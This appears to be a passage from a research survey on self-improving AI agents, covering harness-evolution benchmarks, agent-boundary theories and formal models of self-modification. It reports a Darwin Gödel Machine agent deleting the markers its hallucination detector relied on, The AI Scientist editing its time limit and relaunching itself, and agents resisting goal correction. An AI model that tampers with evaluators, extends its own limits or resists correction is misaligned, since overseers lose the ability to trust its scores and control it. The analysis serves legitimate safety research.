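|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
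| Evolution without limits | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| Limits on proposals only | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| Limits on acceptance only | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

Evolution without limits gained 3.4 points on the tasks used in the search but only 0.6 on the other benchmarks. RRSI gained 1.1 points on the search tasks and 3.9 on the other benchmarks, where its largest gain was 4.7 points, on JobBench. A team that looked only at the search tasks would have chosen evolution without limits, the version that improved less on the other benchmarks. Agentic Harness Engineering, which gained nothing in Wang, Zhu and colleagues' final test, also finished slightly below the starting harness on the three other benchmarks.

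Less of the gain carried over in programming. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, RRSI raised the score by 14.1 points (from 64.6 to 78.7) on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the benchmark it used for the search. The same harness raised the score on SWE-bench Verified by only 2.2 points (from 76.8 to 79.0). Overfitting does not explain all of the difference, because an edit can improve terminal work and still be of little use in repairing software.

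Other machine-learning methods may also help. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes SkillEvoReg, which adapts *dropout*, a technique that discourages a neural network from relying on particular combinations of features. SkillEvoReg hides random parts of a written skill while the agent practises, then uses the result to revise the skill.

| System | What it can edit | When the edit takes effect | What decides whether it stays | What remains fixed |
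|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Harness | One file of instructions, tools, sub-agents and run limits | In the next round | A gain on one set of tasks and no loss on the other | Model, evaluation system, acceptance rule |
| RRSI | The whole harness | In the next round | The critic, the noise band and the cost rule | Model, tasks, scoring, limits on the search |

### Edits that suit one model and not another

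The result of an acceptance test depends on both the edit and the model that runs it. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how well models write useful updates separately from how well they benefit from them. They used seven models to write updates and six to solve tasks, on three benchmarks. The agent attempted each task before the system learned from it, so a lesson could improve only later scores.

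The choice of model to write the skills made little difference. On each benchmark, the average gains from the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, produced the largest gain on SkillsBench, 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. In one data-processing task, the agent had not filtered for one type of event. Both models wrote skills that prescribed the same steps, and either skill let the agent finish the task.

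The ability to benefit varied much more. On SWE-bench Verified, the mid-range Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points, while the weaker Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 gained 2.6. These figures are probably a little high, because Lin and colleagues report the best result from three writers for each model. Claude already solved most of the tasks, so it had less to gain. Qwen3-32B had plenty of room to improve, but it opened the stored skills only 25% of the time, compared with about 96% for strong models. When it opened one, it followed the instructions less closely as the task went on.

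A good edit may fail its test because the model did not use it. A system that only compares scores would then discard a useful skill. To avoid this, the system could also check the record of the run to see whether the agent opened the skill.

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) reached a different conclusion about writing updates. It found clear differences in seven of ten pairs of models, and newer models were generally better at improving a harness. Different tasks may explain the disagreement. Lin and colleagues' models filled in a fixed procedure, mostly by writing skills, while those in *HarnessOpt-Bench* had to design the search themselves. A small model may be able to write a good note about a mistake but not plan a long series of experiments. This would also fit the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), where GPT-3.5 made its own improver worse.

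*HarnessDev* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the harder problem of building a complete harness from a minimal starting point and a few example cases, then revising it using feedback from tasks. The evaluation covered 2,207 tasks and counted tokens as well as successes, so wasteful designs could be identified even when they scored well.

The new harnesses performed much worse than mature human-made ones in programming and in search and research. They matched or beat the human-made harnesses chosen for comparison in writing and in machine-learning experiments. Later revisions brought some gains, but these were unstable, depended strongly on which model ran the harness, and only partly carried over to held-out tasks.

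### A perfect score from deleted markers

Larger samples and stricter rules help only if a higher score means better work. An experiment in the appendix to *Darwin Gödel Machine* shows how a score can rise without the work improving.

When its context was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool request and the result as ordinary text, without using the tool. In one log, it reported that six database tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, although it had run none. Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave the DGM the goal of preventing these hallucinations.

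Code hidden from the agent detected the hallucinations by searching the logs for special markers. The agent's code added these markers whenever the agent really used a tool, so if they also appeared in text that the model had written, the model was imitating a tool call.

Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks, which seemed enough because an agent that hallucinated in one task was likely to hallucinate in the others. On each task, an agent could earn up to 1 point for a log without hallucinations. It could earn up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model, but only if the log had no hallucinations. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

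The run lasted 150 rounds. Agent 96 scored 1.67, the score an agent would get with full marks on two tasks and 1 point on the third. The first edits leading to it improved the records of tool use, so the program could better tell real calls from invented ones. Later edits added several attempted remedies, including deleting an invented call from the model's text. Zhang, Hu and colleagues judged that this agent had reduced the problem without objective hacking.

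Agent 114 reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two edits to the starting agent, but the model could still invent tool calls. The second edit had removed the markers that the detector relied on from the agent's records, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector could no longer find invented calls.

The edit looks like ordinary tidying. It replaced three marked entries with one structured entry for the tool's name, input and result, and according to a comment in the code, the purpose was to change the format. The result could have happened without any intention to cheat, as could STOP's deletion of the budget instructions.

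Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that objective hacking was more frequent when the agents could read the checking code, but they give no rates. Hiding the code makes it harder to write an edit aimed at the detector, but an edit can still defeat the detector by accident. It also does not protect evidence that passes through the part of the agent that can be edited. Agent 114 did not need to see the checking code, because its own source file produced the markers.

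Better sampling would not have caught the problem either. Without markers to find, the detector would have reported no hallucinations whether it checked three tasks or 300. Self-Harness's rule would probably accept the edit, because the edit raises scores on both unseen and familiar tasks. RRSI's critic might also miss it, since it contains no answers or task names.

The evaluator needs evidence the agent cannot alter. A fixed program could run the tool requests and keep its own log, which the evaluator could compare with the model's text. The agent could then reorganize its records without affecting its score. For safety rules, Zhang, Hu and colleagues similarly suggest an unmodifiable part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest. In the hallucination experiment, the agent could not change the scoring code, but it could still change the records being scored.

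## Where the agent ends when it can rewrite its own parts

Agent 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) got its perfect score by editing its own source file, and the edit also disabled the detector used to evaluate it. Whether such an edit changes the agent or its environment depends on the *agent boundary*, the line between the parts of a system that count as the agent and the rest, which count as its environment. Unlike a robot in a room, an agent made of files has no visible boundary, because the same command can write to its instructions, to a user's project or to a record that another program will read.

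A hypothetical coding agent is a folder of files that a fixed program runs with a frozen model. It makes four edits in one day.

- It adds a note that the project's tests need a running database.
- It replaces its file-editing tool with a more precise one.
- It rewrites its meta-agent, the code that decides what to improve next.
- It shortens a log that its evaluator reads when scoring it.

Researchers have drawn the line in several ways, and the results differ for some of these edits.

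### Control and coupling

Sumers and colleagues suggest using controllability and coupling to decide where an agent ends and its environment begins. In their example, Wikipedia is outside the agent because other people may change it without warning, but an offline copy can count as internal memory if only the agent can write to it. Similarly, they treat running code on an internal virtual machine as part of the agent's reasoning, but running it on an outside computer, which may have security holes, as an action on the environment.

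Coupling is how much the parts depend on one another. Suppose a system uses one prompt to propose solutions and another to evaluate them. If someone designed the two prompts to work together, Sumers and colleagues would call the system one agent. If each prompt is useful without the other, it may make more sense to call them two agents.

The invented agent's notes, tool and meta-agent pass both tests, provided nobody else writes to them. The log is harder to classify. It is controllable because only the agent writes to it, but the evaluator depends on it at least as much as the agent does. Sumers and colleagues give no rule for a part that one side controls but both depend on.

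*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) borrows and simplifies the idea of controllability, defining the environment as an external module that the agent cannot modify. The environment includes a compiler, a knowledge base such as Wikipedia and a second language model acting as judge, but not working memory or prompts, which the agent can change directly.

This definition works well for the systems in their survey, most of which have fixed tools, but badly for a coding agent, whose job is to modify a user's project. The project would not count as environment, but the agent's own frozen model would, because the agent cannot modify it. The word "external" may already exclude the model, but then the definition presupposes the boundary it is supposed to draw. Wikipedia is also a doubtful example, since an agent with a browser could edit it. Sumers and colleagues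 leave it outside the agent because other people can change it, and that reason still holds if the agent can edit it too.

Ke and colleagues treat the judge as part of the environment because its verdicts do not depend on the agent. This reason does not apply to a judge that reads the invented agent's log.

### The designers' own list

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues list what the system may edit, including prompts, tool code, output parsing, memory and logging, error handling, control flow, and the number and arrangement of model calls. They place the model, the evaluator and the other fixed parts outside what they call the editable boundary.

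The boundary of an agent differs from the boundary of what it can edit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues define an agent as any computable program, which may include calls to a model or to external tools. The calls are therefore part of the agent, while the model that answers them is outside the editable boundary. A list of what the agent can edit describes its permissions, and has the advantage that anyone can check it by trying to write to each file.

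In the list, logging is editable and the evaluator is fixed. This causes no obvious trouble in *Hyperagents*, because the evaluator scores the agent's answers, not its logs. In a system whose evaluator reads the logs, editable logging would allow an edit like agent 114's.

### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent by how it behaves rather than by which files it can write. An agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would stay the same shape if the pipe were wider.

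Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it heads right, its chance of finding the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The mouse starts heading left. It would also switch if the ice became so slippery that it usually ended up on the wrong side. Because the choice of direction responds to how the world works, Kenton and colleagues classify it as a decision.

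The same method distinguishes goals from means. If the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. This shows that position mattered to the mouse only as a way to get cheese.

By this test, a frozen policy is usually not an agent on its own. An ordinary thermostat will not adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, together, as an agent. They likewise say that in reinforcement learning the training process passes the test, while the trained policy generally does not.

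Language-model agents are harder to classify because their behaviour can change while their weights stay frozen. If a coding agent's edit tool starts to fail, the agent can read the error messages and use the shell instead. It adapts without training, so the model and its context together seem to pass the test. But if the DGM's operators changed the scoring rule, an agent working on a task would not notice and would carry on as before. Behaviour would change only over many rounds, as the outer loop chose different parents. The system that adapts to a new scoring rule is therefore the agents, evaluator and outer loop together, much as the training process is what adapts in reinforcement learning.

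The test can also identify more than one agent in a system. In a common form of reinforcement learning, an *actor* chooses actions and a *critic* predicts the reward for each. Kenton and colleagues' method identifies two agents here: the actor, which aims for high predictions, and the critic, which aims for accurate ones. A model of the same system with fewer variables has only one agent, and they accept both descriptions as accurate. A third description, which treats only the critic as an agent, leads to the false conclusion that the system is not trying to influence its reward. A task agent and a meta-agent could likewise be one agent or two, depending on the level of detail, but some ways of dividing them would hide the system's goal.

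The method has a known fault when several agents share a goal. In a model of a robot helping a person achieve a shared goal, it assigns the decisions of both to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake that needs fixing. This fault would matter for groups of coding agents, which often work toward one score.

### The four edits compared

| Edit | Sumers and colleagues: control and coupling | Ke and colleagues: can the agent modify it? | Zhang, Zhao and colleagues: editable list | Kenton and colleagues: causal test |
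|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a note | Agent, if nobody else writes to the notes | Yes, so not environment | Editable | Part of the policy if each task is modelled separately; the result of an earlier decision if the whole run is modelled |
| Replaces its edit tool | Agent, if nobody else changes the tool | Yes, so not environment | Editable | Same as for the note |
| Rewrites its meta-agent | One agent if the parts depend on each other, two if they are useful separately | Yes, so not environment | Editable | One agent in a coarse model, possibly two in a finer one |
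| Shortens the evaluator's log | Unclear: the agent controls it, but the evaluator depends on it | Yes, so not environment | Editable, though the evaluator is fixed | An outcome the agent affects; whether the edit aims at the score needs an experiment |

The note and the tool cause little disagreement. The log matters most, because the choice of boundary determines whether shortening it counts as routine maintenance of the agent's own log or tampering with the evaluator's.

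Kenton and colleagues propose counterfactual adaptation as a test of whether a system is trying to influence something or merely affects it. To apply this test, researchers could run the search many times with an evaluator that reads the log and many times with one that ignores it. If agents shortened the log equally often in both conditions, the edit would probably be a side effect of tidying. If they shortened it more often when the log affected the score, something in the system would be responding to the evaluator.

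It would help to count proposed and surviving edits separately. Suppose the model proposes shortening the log equally often in both conditions, but agents with that edit become parents more often when the log counts. Then the adaptation comes from selection, and there is no evidence that the model tailored its proposals to the score.

### Machines the agent can reach

If what an agent controls determines its boundary, the agent might grow by gaining access to more machines. Suppose the hypothetical agent finds a password in the project's files, logs in to a company server, and can now change almost anything on it. Under a literal reading of Ke and colleagues' definition, the server would then no longer be part of the environment.

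Sumers and colleagues' version is stricter, because it doesn't count the server as internal while other users can still change it. Oddly, if the agent broke in and then changed the passwords to lock everyone else out, the server would be under its sole control and could count as internal, and so as part of the agent.

A criterion based on coupling avoids most of these problems. The server's payroll program wasn't designed for the agent and works just as well without it, so the program remains part of the environment even if the agent has the password. If the agent copies its memory and control code to the server and starts running from there, those files are part of the agent because its later behaviour depends on them. Control therefore isn't enough to make something part of the agent, and where a file is stored matters less than how the agent uses it.

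Defining the agent's bounds by control alone also creates a practical problem. After a break-in, an investigator needs to be able to say that the agent acted outside its bounds, which would be impossible if those bounds expanded with the agent's access.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Formal theories usually avoid these difficulties by assuming the boundary from the start. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments. The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation o and a reward r, the agent replies with an action a, and the exchange builds up a history

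o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ …

The agent, π, is a function that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible action. The environment, μ, takes the history and gives a probability for each possible observation and reward. In the notation of *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023), the universal intelligence of the agent is

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^{−K(μ)} V_μ^π.

V_μ^π is the total reward π can expect in environment μ, and the set E contains only computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. AIXI has the highest score of any agent. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes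 that the measure is a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly. It is still useful here because its definition shows exactly what a clean boundary requires: one fixed π, one fixed μ at a time, and a fixed set of messages between them.

#### When self-editing fits

An agent that rewrites its own code might seem to have no fixed π. In many cases it does have one. Let x_t be the observation and reward that arrive at step t, and let c_t be everything the agent has stored at that point, including its code, notes and context. The *interpreter* is whatever runs the stored files, namely the frozen model together with the computer and the software that cannot change. It produces an action and a new set of stored files:

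a_t = G(c_t, x_t)

c_{t+1} = F(c_t, x_t).

The files change, but F and G do not. The agent starts with known files c₁, so x₁ determines both the first action and c₂. Then x₂ determines the second action and c₃, and so on. Substituting each step into the next removes the files from the description and leaves

a_t = π(x₁, x₂, …, x_t).

Legg and Hutter define an agent as a fixed function, π, of what it has received. An agent that rewrites its own prompts, code and memory still fits this definition, because its edits are steps in calculating π and don't change π itself.

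Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same history can lead to different files. The argument still works if the random choices are independent of the environment. With h_t for the history up to the current observation and reward,

π(a_t | h_t) = Σ_c P(c_t = c | h_t) × P(a_t | c, x_t).

For each possible set of files c, the formula multiplies the probability that the agent now has those files by the probability that it would then take the action.

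Legg and Hutter's example of an environment, a guessing game with two coins, illustrates this. The player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is always 1, which wins half the time. Suppose a program stores the rule "guess 1" in a file. If two heads come up in more than half of the first 100 rounds, it then overwrites the file with "guess 2". If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and exactly one in 32%, so the rewrite will nearly always happen and will double the player's winnings from then on. A second program never edits anything, but every time it guesses, it looks back at the first 100 results and applies the same condition. The two programs make identical guesses in every possible game, so they have the same π and the same Υ.

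In this framework, self-modification cannot be seen from outside, so the measure does not distinguish an agent that rewrote its code from one that consulted its memory. It gives the whole self-editing process a single score, which does not rise as the agent improves, because the policy π already includes all the later improvements. When researchers report that an agent's score rose from 20% to 50%, they are dividing the process into versions and treating each as a separate policy.

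Tampering with the evaluator's log does not break the framework either. If shortening the log raises the reward, that is a property of the environment μ, and an agent that discovers it gets a higher V, so objective hacking counts as success under this measure.

### Where the fixed policy breaks down

#### Other people's edits

The derivation requires each edit to depend only on the agent's own history and random choices. If two runs are identical until a colleague deletes a line from the notes in one of them, the two agents may then act differently despite having the same history, so no single function of the history describes both. The same problem arises when the operator and the agent can both edit a persona file, and when the model provider installs a new model under the old name, although in the second case it is the interpreter that changes.

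One solution is to treat the notes as part of the environment and loading them as an observation. The colleague's deletion is then an ordinary event in the environment, and π is fixed again. But the agent now consists only of the model and the program that runs it, and writing a note is an action on the environment, just like editing a user's project. The opposite solution is to include the colleague in the agent, which is formally sound but rarely useful.

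A single agent in the DGM's archive also fails the condition, because the new code depends partly on the hidden tests that o1 saw, which are not in the agent's history. The entire DGM, including o1 and the outer loop, comes much closer to meeting it.

#### Edits that change the timing

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment waits for the agent's next action. They say that taking turns is not a serious restriction, which seems fair for an agent of constant speed. But self-editing can change an agent's speed. A new routine that checks every answer three times might improve the agent's choices but delay them too long, because a real server does not wait. If an edit leaves the program in an endless loop, π gives no action for some histories.

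A time limit can become part of what an agent edits. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from the company Sakana AI that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. When some experiments ran over the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of running processes grew until a person stepped in.

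If the agent can change its time limit, a correct description of this system includes the file that contains the limit and the effect of editing it, rather than treating the limit as a fixed fact about the environment. Whether an edit works depends on which program enforces the limit. The agent can extend a limit that is set and enforced in a script it can write to, but if a separate process stops that script after an hour, the script will still stop, whatever number the agent writes.

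A theorist can fix the timing problem by counting every second as a step and treating thought as the action "do nothing". The policy π then depends on the computer's speed, which may depend on what other programs are running, so the agent's boundary moves again, this time because of shared hardware.

#### New channels and copies

Legg and Hutter also assume fixed sets of possible actions and observations. Replacing an edit tool usually fits this assumption, because the new tool makes the same kinds of request to the operating system as the old one. An edit that opens a network connection or switches on a camera adds actions or observations that the original sets did not include. A theorist could include every possible connection from the start only if they knew in advance what the agent might find.

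The sandbox in *Hyperagents* helps keep such a description accurate. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues run the agents' code in containers, which are isolated environments with their own files, and restrict the agents' workspace. The containers have no general access to outside networks, and their time, memory and computation are limited. These precautions are for safety, but they also hold the channels and the timing roughly constant.

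Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent may not have well-defined inputs and outputs if its environment is much larger than it is and contains other copies of it. In their example, two copies of an agent called Emmy have had the same experiences and run the same code. Depending on where she draws the boundary around herself, Emmy might think she controls both copies' actions or only her own. Copies also complicate the Legg–Hutter measure, which compares different agents in the same environment, because an environment that runs a copy of the agent being tested is different for each agent. A coding agent could meet a practical version of this problem if its evaluator imported code from the agent's own folder, since an edit to that code would change both the agent's answer and how it was marked.

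### Whether it is still the same agent

A self-rewriting agent also needs a boundary in time, since its next version may have different tools, notes and instructions. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that even ordinary language-model agents lack a stable identity. They set out four conditions:

- *Identifiability*: an observer can tell what is the agent and what is not.
- *Continuity*: it remains the same agent during a session.
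- *Persistence*: it remains the same agent from one session to another.
- *Consistency*: its descriptions and actions do not contradict each other.

They argue that language-model agents struggle with these because of the models inside them. A model is stateless, may answer the same request differently each time, and can react strongly to small changes in wording. It also receives everything as text, including the description of the agent it is supposed to be.

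Perrier and Bennett accept that memory and tools make an agent more coherent, but deny that this solves the problem, because the model processes memory as more input text. Memory can also blur an agent's boundary. If two agents use the same model and some of the same notes, it is unclear whether they are two agents or two views of one system. A single agent may switch from one set of notes to another. Several agents may share tools, and a tool may be so entangled with an agent's code that the two can't be told apart.

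Perrier and Bennett respond to the objection that people and companies also change without anyone doubting their identity. They argue that a person persists however anyone describes them, a company relies on stable legal practices, and a traditional program relies on its formal code, but a language-model agent has nothing comparable to fix its identity. They also consider the objection that identity doesn't matter as long as the system works, and concede that the consequences may be small in low-risk uses and that the size of the problem is largely an empirical question. The paper doesn't measure the size of the problem, but proposes that developers test how stable an agent's identity is throughout development and use.

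Self-rewriting agents are in one way easier to identify than this argument suggests. Their editable parts are files, so anyone with access can compare two versions line by line, and the DGM's archive keeps the earlier versions. These files help identify an agent somewhat as formal code identifies a traditional program, although the model's output still varies randomly.

A list of changed lines does not settle whether the agent is still the same. A one-line fix to a tool and a one-line change to a persona file look equally small, but the second could affect every conversation. The answer may also depend on why someone is asking. A programmer trying to reproduce a fault needs the exact files and model. A company deciding whether last month's safety test still applies needs to know whether any later edit could have changed the behaviour it tested. A company finding out who deleted a database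 mainly needs to know which process had the password.

### How far the boundary is a choice

Some of this disagreement may have no correct resolution. Sumers and colleagues let practitioners choose whichever boundary they prefer, as long as it is consistent and useful for their work. Similarly, the formal method of Kenton and colleagues labels something a decision, a goal or neither depending on which variables the researcher included. If a model of the invented agent included the log but not the score that the evaluator computes from it, the method would label the log itself as the agent's goal. Legg and Hutter also say that their framework describes the roles of agent and environment, not how either works.

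The derivation of π supports this view. Moving the notes from the agent to the environment changed the equations but none of the actions. If two descriptions predict the same behaviour, a researcher can reasonably choose the more convenient one.

Choosing where to draw the agent's boundary does not change which program can write to which file. The evaluator in *Hyperagents* is fixed because the agents have no permission to change it. If the permissions are wrong, an agent may be able to edit a part that every description treats as fixed. According to OpenAI, agents changed evaluation settings on its research computers in July 2026, though this involved unauthorized access to other machines rather than agents rewriting their own scaffolds.

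Zhang, Zhao and colleagues propose, as future work, letting a system modify more and more of itself, including its execution environment and eventually its hardware. Each step would let the agent act on something that was treated as given in the formal description. The derivation would then need a new, lower-level interpreter that the agent still could not change.

For a working system, listing which programs can write to each file and which rely on it would be more useful than any single definition of the agent. The designers could check the list by attempting each forbidden write. For the hypothetical agent, the log would stand out because the agent can write to it and the evaluator relies on its contents.

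## What these systems show about theories of self-modification

A list of the files an agent can write to shows which changes it could make to itself. Long before language-model agents existed, theorists asked which changes a rational agent would choose and when it could trust the result. In most of their models, the agent picks its own successor, judges it by the agent's own goals, and cannot reverse the change. Recent systems usually differ in all three respects, so they test the theory only in part.

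### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite any part of its own software once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, a *proof searcher*, and axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its rewards and whatever it knows about its environment. Its utility u is the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life. The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof of the *target theorem*,

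u(switch now) > u(keep searching).

When it finds such a pair, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the searcher.

The test is demanding because its right-hand side covers every better rewrite the searcher might find later. Suppose the machine earns 1 point per step, has 1,000 steps left and has found a rewrite that would earn 2 points per step. Switching now would earn 2,000 points, ignoring any changes after the switch. If another 100 steps of searching would turn up a rewrite that earns 3 points per step, waiting would earn 100 + 900 × 3 = 2,800, so the theorem is false and the search continues. If finding that rewrite would take 800 steps, waiting would earn 800 + 200 × 3 = 1,400, so the machine should switch now. Schmidhuber therefore describes any rewrite that passes the test as globally optimal, provided that the axioms are consistent.

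The proof must also account for all the later rewrites that this one would lead to. The machine therefore lacks the fixed top-level meta-agent that *Hyperagents* set out to make editable.

However, the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove. Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof in a given system. Many others have proofs that take too long to find. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. With ten possible instructions, finding a program of 20 instructions could take around 10²⁰ times as long as running it. For a coding agent, the axioms would also have to describe how a model with billions of weights responds to a new prompt, and nobody knows how to write such axioms in a useful form.

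### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Even with unlimited time, a proof-based agent has trouble trusting a successor that reasons as it does. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show this with an agent that has three parts. A *fallback policy* provides a safe default action. An untrusted *suggester* proposes another action, with a proof that it is at least as good as the default. A *verifier* checks the proof and uses the default if the proof fails.

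Suppose the proposed action is a minor rewrite that leaves these three parts in place. The agent tries to prove that its successor will do at least as well as its fallback policy. The obvious argument is that the successor departs from its default only when it has a proof, and that whatever it proves is true. To establish the second claim, the agent's proof system T has to prove statements of the form "if T proves φ, then φ is true".

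Löb's theorem (1955) rules this out. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system that trusts itself about a statement can immediately prove that statement. In the argument, □φ means "T proves φ", and S is the sentence "if T proves S, then φ", which logicians can construct by standard methods.

1. If T proves S, then T also proves □S, and the two together give φ. T can verify this reasoning, so it proves □S → □φ.
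2. Suppose T trusts itself about φ, so that it proves □φ → φ. With step 1, it proves □S → φ.
3. That statement is S, so T has proved S. It can verify that it has, which gives □S, and step 2 then gives φ.

The argument holds whether or not φ is true. If the agent trusted its own system about claims like "this action is at least as good as the default", it could prove that claim for every action, including terrible ones. An agent that relies on standard set theory has no basis for this trust, so it cannot justify even an obviously safe rewrite in this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*.

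An agent that trusts its later versions too much has the opposite problem. Suppose its goal is for a button to be pressed at some point, no matter when. It reasons that it can safely wait, because its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*, and note that a system using probabilities instead of proofs ran into nearly the same problem.

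Their partial solutions use a series of proof systems. In one series, T₁ is standard set theory plus the assumption that whatever set theory proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that starts with T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites there is no weaker system left in the series. Another series never runs out, but it supports trust only in claims of a restricted form, such as "the AI does not destroy the world before time t". Limits on computing power do not remove the obstacle by themselves, since Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same problem in standard logics of knowledge and belief, and proposes two logics that avoid it.

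### Reasoning about a smarter successor

An agent usually creates a successor to be better than itself. It cannot predict the successor's choices in detail, because if it could, it would already be as capable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, calls this the Vingean principle in *New report* (2015), which presents another paper by Fallenstein and Soares. The institute calls reliable reasoning about such successors *Vingean reflection*. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they had good reason to expect strong ones because they knew how it searched for them.

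A property is said to *tile* if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for tiling results in agents that maximize expected utility, because Löb's theorem does not carry over directly to probabilistic reasoning. In their most realistic theorem, the agent knows that its later choices will follow its decision rule but does not know what those choices will be. Under certain assumptions, it never strictly prefers to modify itself.

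The assumptions are severe. Each self-modification may change only one of the agent's responses and may not trigger further modifications. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be, at least as well as if it had already worked out that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. They expect some limits to remain even in better theorems, because an agent that changes itself permanently never sees all the consequences, so it cannot fully learn whether the change was good.

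### Three ways to value a changed self

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, set aside the problem of proof and ask what an agent would want. In their model, every action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. An agent that leaves itself alone simply picks the one it already has. The value of an action is

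E[ u + γV ],

where u is the utility of the next step, V is the value of everything after that, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the future.

Agents can differ in which utility function they use for u and in which policy they assume will choose their future actions when they calculate V. A *hedonistic* agent scores the future with the utility function it will have then. An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function and assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions even after it modifies itself. A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts that the new policy will choose its actions.

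Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the discount factor γ is 0.9, so a utility of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose also that proper play earns 0.5 per step, which is worth 5. After the change, the agent would have no reason to play well and would earn 0.1 per step by the original utility function, which is worth 1.

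| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of using the bug | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Uses the bug |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 | Plays on |

The ignorant agent might damage itself by accident because it sees no difference between modifying itself and not. The hedonistic agent wants to modify itself, and in the worst case would afterwards care only about staying switched on.

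Everitt and colleagues prove that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. A policy that would do worse after any possible next observation has a lower expected value, so the agent does not choose it. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as making its code faster.

The theorem assumes that the agent optimizes perfectly and knows what each modification would do. Its guarantee also has drawbacks, because a realistic agent resists designers who try to correct a mistaken goal, and it may switch off its own exploration or learning if these lower its expected utility. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins, since this changes what the agent observes but not its utility function.

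### When small errors grow

Real agents do not optimize perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relax that assumption using the same model. They first consider an agent whose choices may fall short of the best by up to ε. After t steps of possible self-modification, the value it has lost can be as large as

min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) ),

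where the second term is the most that any agent could earn.

The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. A large loss far ahead counts for little today, so it can fall within the agent's margin of error. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the most an agent could earn is 100. The possible loss is 0.03 at step 100, 1.5 at step 500 and 84 at step 900, and it reaches 100 at about step 917. For an agent that discounts more heavily, with γ = 0.9, the possible loss reaches its maximum by about step 67.

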